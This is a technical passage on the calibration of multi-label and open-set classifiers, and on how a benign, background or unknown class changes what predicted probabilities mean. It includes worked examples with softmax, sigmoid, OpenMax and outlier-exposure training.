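# Calibration of jointly scored multi-label classifiers and the role of a benign class

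## What a probability means when the list of labels may be incomplete

A probabilistic classifier assigns each label on a list a probability of applying to an input, such as a chat message. In multi-class classification, exactly one of the labels is correct. In multi-label classification, an input may have several labels, one, or none. For example, a message can be both a threat and an attempt at fraud, though most messages are neither. The classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the messages it gives a 0.8 probability of fraud are fraud.

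Most lists of labels are incomplete, because some inputs fit none of the labels. Designers often add a benign class, a label meaning that none of the others applies, which may be called "none of the above", "background", "out of scope" or "safe". Other designers leave it out and treat low probabilities on every label as a sign that nothing fits. This choice affects what each probability means. A probability of 0.8 for "fraud" can mean that 80% of such messages are fraud, or that 80% of the harmful ones among them are. In an example below, a classifier's output of 0.8 is correct for the harmful messages, but the frequency over all messages is 0.19.

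### Calibration and how to measure it

*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) sets out three meanings of "calibrated" for classifiers with more than two labels. Here $S$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier outputs, $S_k$ is the probability for label $k$, and $Y$ is the true label.

- Calibration of the top label looks only at the label with the highest probability, $\hat{Y}$. When that probability is $a$, the label should be right in a share $a$ of cases: $P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid S_{\hat{Y}} = a) = a$.
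- Calibration of each label makes the same demand of every entry, high or low: $P(Y = k \mid S_k = a) = a$ for every $k$.
- Calibration of the whole vector takes all the cases that received the same complete list of probabilities $s$, and asks that the labels occur among them in those proportions: $P(Y = k \mid S = s) = s_k$ for every $k$.

If a classifier's whole probability vector is calibrated, then each label and the top label are calibrated too. Calibrating each label separately does not guarantee that the top label is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example of forty cases in which each label is calibrated separately, but in the twenty cases where the highest probability is 0.4, the top label is correct only 35% of the time.

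Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists 82 ways of measuring calibration and describes the top-label kind as the most common. It pools predictions of different labels, which can hide errors. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine a classifier that diagnoses half of all patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. The diagnosis of disease 1 is right 20% of the time and that of disease 2 is always right. The pooled accuracy is 60%, so the measured calibration error is zero, even though 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either diagnosis. When Gupta and Ramdas also condition on the predicted disease, the error is 0.4.

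A benign class makes this kind of pooling likely. If 95% of messages are harmless and "safe" is the top label for nearly all of them, a top-label score mostly reflects how well "safe" is calibrated, and the probabilities of the harms can be far off with little effect on the score. The per-label definition is also the natural one for multi-label problems, since each label is a separate yes/no question.

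Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. Take the $N$ predictions for a label, sort them into $M$ bins by probability, and in each bin $B_m$ compare the average probability $\bar{s}(B_m)$ with the observed share of positives $\bar{y}(B_m)$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}(B_m) - \bar{s}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In a toy example from Silva Filho and colleagues, thirty predictions for one label fall into five bins and the ECE is 0.19. More than half of that comes from one bin, which holds seven predictions that average 0.77, though only two of the seven are positive.

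A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless, or less well calibrated than the figure suggests. One that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, meaning the share of all inputs for which the label is true, has an ECE of zero. ECE can also be low simply because a label is rare. If a harm is present in 1% of messages, a classifier that always outputs 0 has an ECE of 0.01 but never detects the harm. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can only lower the measured error, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fifteen bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 for a model whose true error was at least twice that.

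The Brier score avoids bins. For a yes/no label it is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. It is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a dataset of half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.25, while a model that is always certain and right has a Brier score of 0. The Brier score differs from ECE here because it includes a refinement loss as well as a calibration loss. Refinement loss arises when cases given the same probability have different outcomes.

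AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with a tie counted as ½. It depends only on the order of the scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing change to the scores therefore leaves AUROC the same, while the Brier score can change. Suppose two fraudulent messages get 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmless ones get 0.3 and 0.1. AUROC is 1. Dividing all four probabilities by ten leaves AUROC at 1 but raises the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.42. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) extends the invariance to every non-decreasing map, which is slightly too broad, because a map with flat stretches can create ties between positives and negatives, and these can change AUROC.

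AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the positives are. *PredictaBoard* (2025) considers this an advantage because it makes results comparable between datasets with different proportions of positives. But it also means that AUROC can't show when a change in that proportion makes the scores miscalibrated. Suppose eight of the ten messages scored 0.8 are fraud. If we duplicate every harmless message in the test set, AUROC stays the same, but the observed fraud rate in that group drops from 8 in 10 to 8 in 12.

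### Softmax, sigmoid and the two kinds of joint scoring

A neural classifier first computes a logit for each label, a raw score $s_k$ that can be any number. One of two functions then usually turns logits into probabilities. The softmax divides each label's exponentiated logit by the total,

$$q(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

so the results sum to one. The sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, treats each logit by itself, and the results can sum to anything.

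Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10. If low logits overall were the model's only indication that no label fits, the softmax removes it. The result is a closed-set probability, correct at best on the assumption that one of the listed labels applies. A sigmoid's output does depend on the overall level, because it equals a two-way softmax between each label's logit and a fixed 0, which represents that label not applying.

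Labels that share a softmax influence one another through the normalisation, because raising one logit lowers all the other probabilities. Labels can also influence one another earlier, through the input. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, a classifier that checks the prompts or responses of a language model for harmful content. Its input is one sequence containing the label names followed by the text. Each label's internal representation draws on the text and on all the other labels before a small network reduces it to a logit. The logits for the harm categories then go through sigmoids, so their probabilities need not sum to a fixed total, but adding a name to the list can still change every logit.

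Some systems have both kinds of coupling. *BTZSC* (2026), a text classification benchmark, prompts language models with a list of the candidate labels, each assigned a single character, and applies a softmax to the next-token logits of those characters alone. Others have only the shared normalisation. Kev-4B, one of the models tested in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), scores each option independently of the others and then normalises the scores.

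| | One softmax over all labels | One sigmoid per label |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores each label without seeing the list | Kev-4B | One yes/no question per label |
| Model reads all labels in one input | Language model choosing among listed characters | GLiGuard's harm categories |

The top right cell uses separate scoring, and the other three use joint scoring. How a benign class behaves depends on both the column and the row.

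### Adding one benign logit to a softmax

Take a softmax over harm labels, and write $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ for its denominator. Now add a benign label with logit $s_0$, and suppose the harm logits stay as they were. The benign probability is $p_0 = e^{s_0}/(e^{s_0} + Z)$, which leaves $1 - p_0 = Z/(e^{s_0} + Z)$ for the harms together. For a single harm,

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_0} + Z} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{e^{s_0} + Z} = q(k)\,(1 - p_0).$$

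The new probability is the closed-set probability times the chance that any harm is present. With harm logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a benign logit of 3, the numbers are these:

| Label | Logit | Without benign class | With benign class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 0.665 | 0.237 |
| Threat | 1 | 0.245 | 0.087 |
| Hate | 0 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Benign | 3 | none | 0.644 |

Fraud is 2.72 times as probable as threat in both columns. The probabilities of all three harms are multiplied by 0.356, so their ranking does not change.

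That holds within one message, but the order can change between messages because each has its own $p_0$. A message with a closed-set fraud probability of 0.9 and a benign probability of 0.95 has a final fraud probability of 0.045. This ranks it below a message with a closed-set fraud probability of 0.6 and a benign probability of 0.1, whose final fraud probability is 0.54. A benign class can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of "fraud" across a set of messages, as well as change its calibration.

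The number of benign labels also matters. If the list includes both "safe" and "none of the above", each with a logit of 3, the probability of fraud falls again, from 0.237 to 0.144, even though the message hasn't changed. Choice theorists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A softmax treats a duplicate label as a separate option, so adding one lowers the probability of every other label.

The identity is an instance of the product rule of probability, so it would hold even for a classifier with no softmax. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the same product for an image classifier with a background class for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind the classifier was not set up to label. The best possible such classifier gives label $k$ the probability $p(k \mid x, \text{in}) \cdot p(\text{in} \mid x)$, which is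 the probability of the label given that the input $x$ belongs to the task, times the probability that it does. The algebra fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of the harms. A real classifier still has to estimate both factors, and it can get either wrong.

Leaving out the factor $1 - p_0$ can make a classifier's probabilities far too high. Suppose someone trains and calibrates a closed-set classifier on harmful messages only. On ordinary traffic, it gives "fraud" a probability of 0.8 for 125 messages, of which 30 are harmful and 95 benign. It is perfectly calibrated on the harmful messages, so 24 of the 30 are fraud. None of the benign messages is fraud, so the observed rate is 24 out of 125, or about 0.19.

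The classifier's calibration report was accurate and would have shown no error, but it described a different population. In this group the harmful share is 30/125 = 0.24, and 0.8 × 0.24 gives the 0.19, so a benign class with $p_0 = 0.76$ on these messages would have closed the gap. Recalibrating "fraud" on a sample of all traffic would also have closed it on average, but only while the share of benign messages at that score stayed the same. That recalibration would also apply the same correction to all 125 messages, whereas a benign logit computed from each message could separate the 95 benign messages from the 30 harmful ones.

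### Why the identity breaks when a model reads the labels together

The derivation assumed that adding the benign label to the list leaves the harm logits unchanged. This is true by construction for a model that scores each label alone, but if a model takes the whole list as input, adding a label can change all the logits.

In choice theory, this assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available. It follows from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, and a softmax over fixed logits satisfies it exactly. Rajput and colleagues tested it on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. For every text, they measured the log-odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one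 before and after adding a third option. They repeated calls to separate real shifts from Jev's considerable randomness.

Every kind of added option changed the odds. On two datasets of customer requests, the typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52 nats (units of natural logarithm). Adding a topic from an unrelated domain caused a shift of 0.20 to 0.23 nats, even though that topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 options, the shift reached about 1 nat. The shift was 0.01 to 0.03 nats for Kev-4B, scoring its options one by one, and 0.70 to 1.10 nats for a language model with the options in its prompt. In the fraud example, the log-odds between fraud and threat are 1, which is a ratio of 2.72. A shift of half a nat would change that ratio to 1.65 or 4.48, depending on its direction.

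It is hard to predict which way a longer list will move the odds. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, ran a similar test on Laya, an open model in which the options attend to one another. Each doubling of the list moved the log-odds towards the right answer, by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, whereas in Jev, long lists of unrelated options moved the log-odds away from the right answer. Khan and colleagues also tried to rebuild Laya's answers on long lists from its answers on pairs. They recovered the accuracy to within 4.7 points but missed the probabilities by 9 to 23 points, so changing the list affects which option wins much less than it affects the probability. General-purpose language models are also sensitive to the list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six axioms of rational choice, and the models did worst on the one requiring that the odds between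 two options not depend on what else is offered. Adding an investment portfolio strictly worse than another on the menu shifted the odds between the original two.

None of these experiments added a benign label, and Rajput and colleagues removed the out-of-scope requests from one of their datasets. But if an extra news topic with almost no probability of its own changes the odds between the other labels, a "none of the above" label that takes half the total probability seems likely to change them too. For such a model, the identity is an approximation of unknown quality, and anyone who wants to use it should run the model with and without the benign label and compare the ratios.

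Violating independence of irrelevant alternatives is not always a fault. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, Jev's probability for the right answer fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas a softmax over fixed logits would have cut it to about 0.49. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the wrong answer it duplicated. A model that takes the whole list as input can therefore handle the red bus / blue bus problem at least in part, and two synonyms for "safe" might distort its probabilities less than the arithmetic above suggests.

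### A benign label among sigmoids

With one sigmoid per label, the probabilities do not have to sum to one, so adding a benign label takes no probability away from the other labels. The benign label gives a second, direct estimate of the chance that no harm is present, in addition to what the harm probabilities already imply about it.

The probabilities for a harm label and the benign label can contradict each other. Applying sigmoids to the four logits from the fraud example gives 0.88 for fraud, 0.73 for threat, 0.50 for hate and 0.95 for benign. A benign message is free of all harm, so the probabilities of fraud and benign cannot add up to more than 1.

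How far the harm probabilities pin down the benign one follows from elementary probability. The event "some harm is present" includes the event "fraud is present", so it is at least as probable, and the same goes for each of the other labels. It also cannot be more probable than all the separate harms added up. If the benign label means exactly that no listed harm applies, then

$$\max_k\, p(k) \;\le\; 1 - p_0 \;\le\; \sum_k p(k),$$

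with the right-hand side capped at 1. The lower bound is exact when the rarer harms only ever occur together with the most probable one. The upper bound is exact when no two harms ever occur together, which is the situation a softmax takes for granted.

The bounds on the benign probability are tight when one harm is nearly certain. For example, a fraud probability of 0.9 means the benign probability is at most 0.1. The bounds are loose when many harms are each improbable. If 14 harm labels each have probability 0.02, the chance that at least one applies may be anything from 0.02 to 0.28. It would be $1 - 0.98^{14} = 0.246$ if the harms were independent, but they seldom are, since a message that threatens someone is also more likely than average to be hateful. A system that checks each label against a threshold of 0.5 would pass this message wherever its chance of being harmful falls in that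 range. The 14 probabilities are not enough to determine that chance, but a calibrated benign label is, and this is the best reason to include one in a classifier with sigmoid outputs.

If the probabilities violate the bounds, they are not calibrated as a whole vector, because the label frequencies among cases with identical outputs must obey the bounds. Each label could still be calibrated by itself, if errors on messages with contradictory probabilities are offset by errors on other messages that have the same score for that label. Probabilities can also satisfy the bounds and all be wrong.

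### What "none of these" can mean

So far the benign class has meant that no listed label applies. In practice people use it to mean at least three different conditions, and its probability would have to be calibrated against a different frequency for each.

$p_0$ can mean the probability that a familiar input has no listed label. An ordinary message about lunch is such an input, since the training data contained thousands like it. Annotators can check whether any listed harm is present, so $p_0$ can be compared with an observed frequency. The identity and the coherence bounds apply to this meaning.

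An input may also be unfamiliar, unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that may decline to answer, and calls declining on unfamiliar inputs novelty rejection. Broken sensors, deliberately misleading inputs and changes in the world since training can all trigger it. An unfamiliar input may still have a listed label. For example, a fraud attempt in a language absent from the training data is both unfamiliar and fraud. A softmax over these two labels gets the probabilities wrong because it treats them as mutually exclusive.

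The remaining case is the model's own uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term "ambiguity rejection" for declining to predict for this reason. It arises when the input does not determine the label or when the model is too simple for the true pattern, and more training data fixes neither problem. Suppose that half the messages of some kind are fraud and the other half are threats. The right probabilities are 0.5 for each and 0 for the benign class. If the model gives the benign class 0.4 to represent its uncertainty, the identity forces it to output 0.3 for fraud and 0.3 for threats, which underestimates both.

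Doubt is also a poor substitute for the other two. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) formally treats rejection as an extra label, but its rule simply rejects an input when the highest of the ordinary probabilities falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, that rule would reject none of the 95 benign messages among the 125 above, since the closed-set classifier gave them all 0.8. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same confusion in image classifiers. Photographs showing several ImageNet objects make the models unsure even though they are familiar, while many foreign images don't make them unsure. Using the models' uncertainty to tell those photographs from foreign images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the models on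 average also accepted more than 60% of the foreign ones.

Training an explicit extra class works better, within limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The extra class had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, so its probability could match the observed frequency only where unfamiliar inputs resembled those used in training.

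## OpenMax and the trained background class in image recognition

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying images of $K$ known classes while rejecting images of every other class. A softmax over the known classes can't reject an image by itself, because it assigns probability only to those classes. For example, a network trained on zebras, buses and cups must divide all its probability among those three when given an image of a piano.

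A threshold on the highest probability fails to reject the many unknown images that a network classifies confidently. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, give the example of a linear classifier that separates bicycles from airplanes. Its boundary divides the whole feature space in two, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it labels an object far out on the airplane side as an airplane with high confidence, even if the object resembles neither class. The field calls this danger open space risk, which is roughly the share of the region assigned to a class that lies far from any training example.

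OpenMax adds the missing "unknown" option using only images of the known classes, whereas a background class is trained on outliers, which are images from outside the $K$ classes.

### How OpenMax builds an unknown class

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed OpenMax to replace the softmax in an already trained network. It is based on the idea that a real zebra produces a typical pattern across all the logits, which an image of something else often lacks even when its zebra logit is high. The method has five steps.

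1. For each class $j$, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. Call this average $\mu_j$.
2. Measure the distance of each of those images from $\mu_j$, keep the largest distances (twenty per class in the main experiments), and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests this family for the tail. The fit has a shift $\tau_j$, a scale $\lambda_j$ and a shape $\kappa_j$, and for distances above the shift it gives $F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right)$, which rises from 0 towards 1 as $d$ grows.
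3. For a new image with logits $v_j$, rank the classes by logit and compute a weight for the top $\alpha$ of them. The class at rank $r$ gets $w_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - r}{\alpha} F_j(d_j)$, where $d_j$ is the image's distance from $\mu_j$. All other classes keep a weight of 1.
4. Multiply each logit by its weight, and give everything removed to the unknown class: $\hat{v}_0 = \sum_j v_j (1 - w_j)$.
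5. Apply a softmax to all $K+1$ revised logits. Reject the image if the unknown class wins or if the winner's probability falls below a threshold.

Suppose the three-class network gives a picture of a horse the logits 5 for zebra, 2 for bus and 1 for cup. The average zebra has logits (9, 2, −2), so the horse's distance from it is $\sqrt{4^2 + 0^2 + 3^2} = 5$. The average bus has logits (−1, 10, 1), so the horse's distance from it is 10. Let both Weibull fits have shift, scale and shape all equal to 2, and let $\alpha$ be 3.

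| | Zebra | Bus | Cup | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | none |
| $F_j(d_j)$ | 0.895 | 1.000 | not needed | none |
| Weight | 0.404 | 0.667 | 1 | none |
| Revised logit | 2.02 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 3.65 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.732 |

The softmax is 94% sure of a zebra, while OpenMax rejects the picture.

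Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They combined 50,000 of those images with 15,000 photographs from categories that ImageNet had dropped and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that networks label with near certainty though people see nothing recognizable in them. OpenMax got 3,450 more of the 80,000 images right than the best softmax threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without a threshold. It was unlikely to reject an unknown class that was a close variant of a known one, such as another species of shark.

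*MetaMax* (2022) kept OpenMax's Weibull fit but applied it to the scores of the non-matching classes, which gives each fit more data and removes the need for class averages. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) reports that many later methods abandoned such fits because of the computation they required, and that simple thresholds on softmax scores remained in wide use.

### Why recalibrated logits are not calibrated probabilities

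Bendale and Boult use "calibration" to mean adjusting scale and sensitivity. They suggest choosing the tail size, $\alpha$ and the rejection threshold by F-measure, which combines precision and recall and so evaluates decisions. None of the five steps compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

In the horse example, an ordinary benign logit with the same $p_0$ of 0.732 would lower the cup's probability from 0.017 to 0.005. OpenMax instead triples it to 0.052, because it shrinks the zebra and bus logits on the evidence that the picture is unlike either class, and leaves the cup's logit unchanged.

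The result also depends on a constant that training leaves undetermined. Adding 2 to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, or the distances, since the class averages shift by the same amount. But OpenMax multiplies the logits by its weights, so the shift changes its output. The probability of the unknown class rises from 0.73 to 0.83, and "cup" overtakes "zebra" as the most probable known class. Two networks with identical softmax outputs on every image can therefore give different probabilities that an image is unknown.

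A deeper problem is that $F_j$ describes only known images. Suppose the fitted tail covers the most distant 2% of zebras, so that a value of 0.895 means about 0.2% of real zebras lie as far out as the horse. Calculating the probability that the picture is unknown also requires knowing how often unknown images lie that far out and how common they are. Suppose 10% of unknown images lie that far out. If half of the images that the network labels "zebra" are unknown, the correct probability is 0.98. If 1% are, it is 0.34. OpenMax outputs 0.73 in both cases. Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the unknown class controls open space risk, but this guarantee concerns where the classifier accepts images, and it holds even when the scores are badly calibrated.

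### Training on outliers

In 1990, Ofer Matan and colleagues introduced an early precursor of the background class that used no outliers. They added a constant $e^a$ to the denominator of the softmax, which amounts to adding a "none of the above" label with the same logit $a$ for every image. A trained background class instead computes this logit from each image, and learns to do so from outliers, which are examples of unknown images labelled $K+1$.

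Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, objected that this forces every kind of unknown object into one region of the network's internal space, however little the objects have in common. Their alternative, the entropic open-set loss, keeps only the $K$ known outputs and trains the network to spread its probability evenly on outliers. For an image of known class $c$ the loss is the usual $-\log S_c(x)$, where $S_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of $c$. For an outlier it is

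$$-\frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \log S_c(x),$$

which is smallest when every class gets exactly $1/K$. At test time a low highest probability then signals an unknown image. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), uses the same flat target for classifiers. It draws the outliers from a large and varied auxiliary dataset, in the hope that the network will also become unsure about kinds of image it has never met.

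Dhamija and colleagues compared the designs in two settings. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and used characters from the Devanagari script as unknown test images. They trained a larger network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with half of the object groups in the related CIFAR-100 as outliers. The unknown test images were the other half and photographs of house numbers. The table shows the percentage of known images that each network accepted and labelled correctly when its threshold let through 1% of the unknown ones.

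| Training | Devanagari characters | House numbers | Unseen CIFAR-100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without outliers | 7.8 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Background class | 75.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8 | 42.8 | 35.0 |

The flat target does much better than the background class on the digits. On photographs, it does about as well as the background class in one test and worse than using no outliers in the other. Another variant, which also pushes the network's internal response to outliers towards zero, reached 50.7% on house numbers. The digit result seems a weaker guide to real use because that network had only two internal features. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a reject class did worse than outlier exposure in their own trials.

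### Why the designs estimate the same quantities

Bitterwolf and colleagues asked what each of these methods would output if training worked perfectly. They found that the methods combine the closed-set probabilities $q(k)$ with the probability $p_0$ that the image is an outlier.

A classifier with a background class outputs $p_0$ directly and, by the identity from the previous section, gives each known class probability $(1-p_0)\,q(k)$. A separate discriminator, a yes/no classifier trained to tell known images from outliers, estimates $1-p_0$ with one sigmoid. Multiplying this estimate by an ordinary classifier's probability for each known class, and assigning the remaining $p_0$ to the background, gives the same $K+1$ numbers.

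The flat target leads to a different formula. Consider all the training images that look like $x$. A share $1-p_0$ of them are known images, whose labels occur in the proportions $q(k)$. The remaining share $p_0$ are outliers, and each has the target $1/K$ for every class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is smallest when the output equals the average target, so the ideal network outputs

$$(1-p_0)\,q(k) + \frac{p_0}{K}.$$

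If an image has closed-set probabilities of 0.90 for zebra, 0.07 for bus and 0.03 for cup, and $p_0$ is 0.6, the ideal background-class network gives "zebra" 0.36, which is the true frequency in the training mixture. The ideal network with a flat target gives it 0.56, because it assigns a third of the outlier probability to "zebra". A network trained with outlier exposure is therefore miscalibrated on mixed traffic even when it fits its targets perfectly, although the excess shrinks as $K$ grows and is negligible with a thousand classes.

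A later correction can't recover the two quantities either, because the $K$ outputs sum to one and so contain only $K-1$ free numbers, while $q$ and $p_0$ together have $K$. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the loss with a network that names the country that issued a one-euro coin and is trained with poker chips as outliers. The coins have a national side that differs by country and a common side that doesn't. The network should give each country $1/K$ for the common side, but it also learns to give each country $1/K$ for a poker chip, where the correct probability is zero. A background class distinguishes the two cases, since its extra output is near 0 for the coin and near 1 for the chip.

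The floor of $1/K$ also matters when researchers measure calibration with unknown images present. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with test sets in which half of the images were outliers, and found that outlier exposure lowered the calibration error. But in a ten-class problem the highest probability can't go below 0.1, even for an image that fits none of the labels. If half of the test images are such outliers and they fall in a separate bin, they add at least 0.05 to the ECE. Subtracting the floor and rescaling would correct the confidence for the poker chips, but it would also give the coin's common side a probability of zero.

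Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues support the idea that the designs differ little as detectors. They trained the same kind of network in each way and set the threshold to accept 95% of the known images. Averaged over five combinations of known classes and training outliers, an ordinary classifier accepted 60.8% of the unknown images, outlier exposure 19.5%, the background class 19.3%, and a discriminator that shared its internal layers with the classifier 18.9%. Sharing layers helped on CIFAR-10, where the shared discriminator accepted 19.6% of the unknown images and one trained as a separate network accepted 23.5%.

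The equivalence assumes ideal training, and detection scores don't measure whether the designs are equally well calibrated. The derivation also assumes that each known image has exactly one label, so it doesn't cover networks that can give an image several labels or none. Those networks have separate out-of-distribution scores.

### Which outliers, and how many

In all three designs $p_0$ refers to the outliers used in training. By Bayes' rule,

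$$p_0 = \frac{p(x \mid \text{out})\,\pi}{p(x \mid \text{out})\,\pi + p(x \mid \text{in})\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the training mixture and $p(x \mid \text{out})$ describes how those outliers are distributed. Changing the collection changes the right answer for the same picture.

The effect is large. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a background class for CIFAR-10 on OpenImages, a collection of millions of varied photographs. A threshold on its probability $p_0$ let through 0.05% of new OpenImages pictures and 2.4% of house numbers, but 72% of CIFAR-100 pictures, which resemble the known classes most. A softmax threshold on an ordinary classifier with no background class let through 60% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. When the two CIFAR sets were swapped, the figures were 94% and 81%. So $p_0$ was worse than a plain softmax threshold at detecting unknown images that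 closely resemble the known classes.

Thresholding the highest known-class probability, $(1-p_0)\max_k q(k)$, reduced the 72% to 55%. This score is high only if the image looks both familiar and easy to classify, so it depends less on the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest option when the unknown images are unpredictable.

It helps to train on outliers that are hard to tell from the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with handwritten letters as outliers also rejected photographs, but one trained with photographs as outliers did not learn to reject letters. However, someone has to know in advance which outliers will be hard. *BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) still describes methods of this type as quite sensitive to the choice of outliers. It avoids collecting any by pasting known objects onto the scenery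 of other images, so that a network can't recognise a fish by the water around it. In a preliminary test with twelve known and six unknown classes, this raised the AUROC for detecting unknown objects from 67.2% to 69.5% on ordinary photographs, and from 59.0% to 83.6% when the known objects appeared in unfamiliar surroundings. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.1% to 76.4%. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, can use a list of negative labels in words instead of collected outliers.

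The proportion of outliers is easier to correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that changing $\pi$ never changes how an ideal $p_0$ ranks images, but the probability itself can change a great deal. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of known images and outliers gives an image a $p_0$ of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of images in use are unknown, the odds shrink by a factor of 19 and the right $p_0$ is 0.32. If the image's closed-set zebra probability is 0.9, it should then get 0.61 for "zebra", but the uncorrected network gives it 0.09.

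With a softmax, subtracting $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ from the background logit makes exactly this correction. The correction requires an estimate of how common unknown images are. It also assumes that unknown images look like the training outliers, an assumption that failed on CIFAR-100.

### Fitting the unknown-class probability to a frequency

Some recent work adjusts the unknown-class probability. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) concerns classifiers that output a set of labels designed to contain the true label with a chosen frequency. It describes the unknown-class probabilities of open-set classifiers as "often miscalibrated". Such a classifier includes "unknown" in nearly every set if these probabilities are too high, and in almost none if they are too low.

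The proposed remedy rescales these probabilities so that their average matches a Good–Turing estimate, which infers the chance of a new label from how many labels have appeared only once. If 40 labels occur once among 1,000 training images, the estimate is that about 4% of new images will have an unseen label. If a classifier's unknown-class probabilities average 12%, rescaling would lower that average to about 4%. It would not change how the images rank by unknown-class probability. To see how novelty scores relate to real novelty, the method also fits the classifier on 80% of the training data, scores the other 20%, and records which of those images have labels missing from the 80%.

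The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability of an unknown class a frequency to match without any collected outliers, which neither OpenMax nor a background class can do. But matching that frequency makes the probability correct only on average, which is a much weaker property than calibration at every level of probability. The estimate also works only if new images come from the same source as the training data and rare classes appear at their natural rate. CIFAR-10 has thousands of images of every class and no label that occurs only once, so its Good–Turing estimate would be zero, no matter how many unknown objects appear in later images.

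Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect with other kinds of score. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures uncertainty by slightly perturbing a network's parameters and observing how much its predictions change. The uncertainty scores of known and unknown classes overlap when the classes themselves overlap, so the method adds a second detection stage.

*Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) splits the unknown class into several classes. It addresses active learning, in which a model chooses which images people should label next. Some of these images belong to no known class. The method keeps them, estimates by clustering how many unknown classes they contain, and trains an auxiliary output over the known and estimated classes. That output is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities, and a penalty pulls it towards uniform where the evidence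 favours a wrong class. This should reduce overconfidence, but it also makes the total probability of "unknown" depend on the estimated number of unknown classes. With ten known classes and an image that provides no evidence for any class, the unknown classes have a total probability of 5/15 (0.33) if the method estimates five of them and 40/50 (0.80) if it estimates forty.

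## Classifiers with an extra class for handing the case to an expert

Some extra classes describe what the system should do next, rather than describing the input as a background class does. For example, an X-ray classifier can have an output that means "abstain" or "pass this scan to a radiologist". Such a class can lead to the right decisions even when its probability doesn't match the frequency its name suggests.

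### Chow's rule

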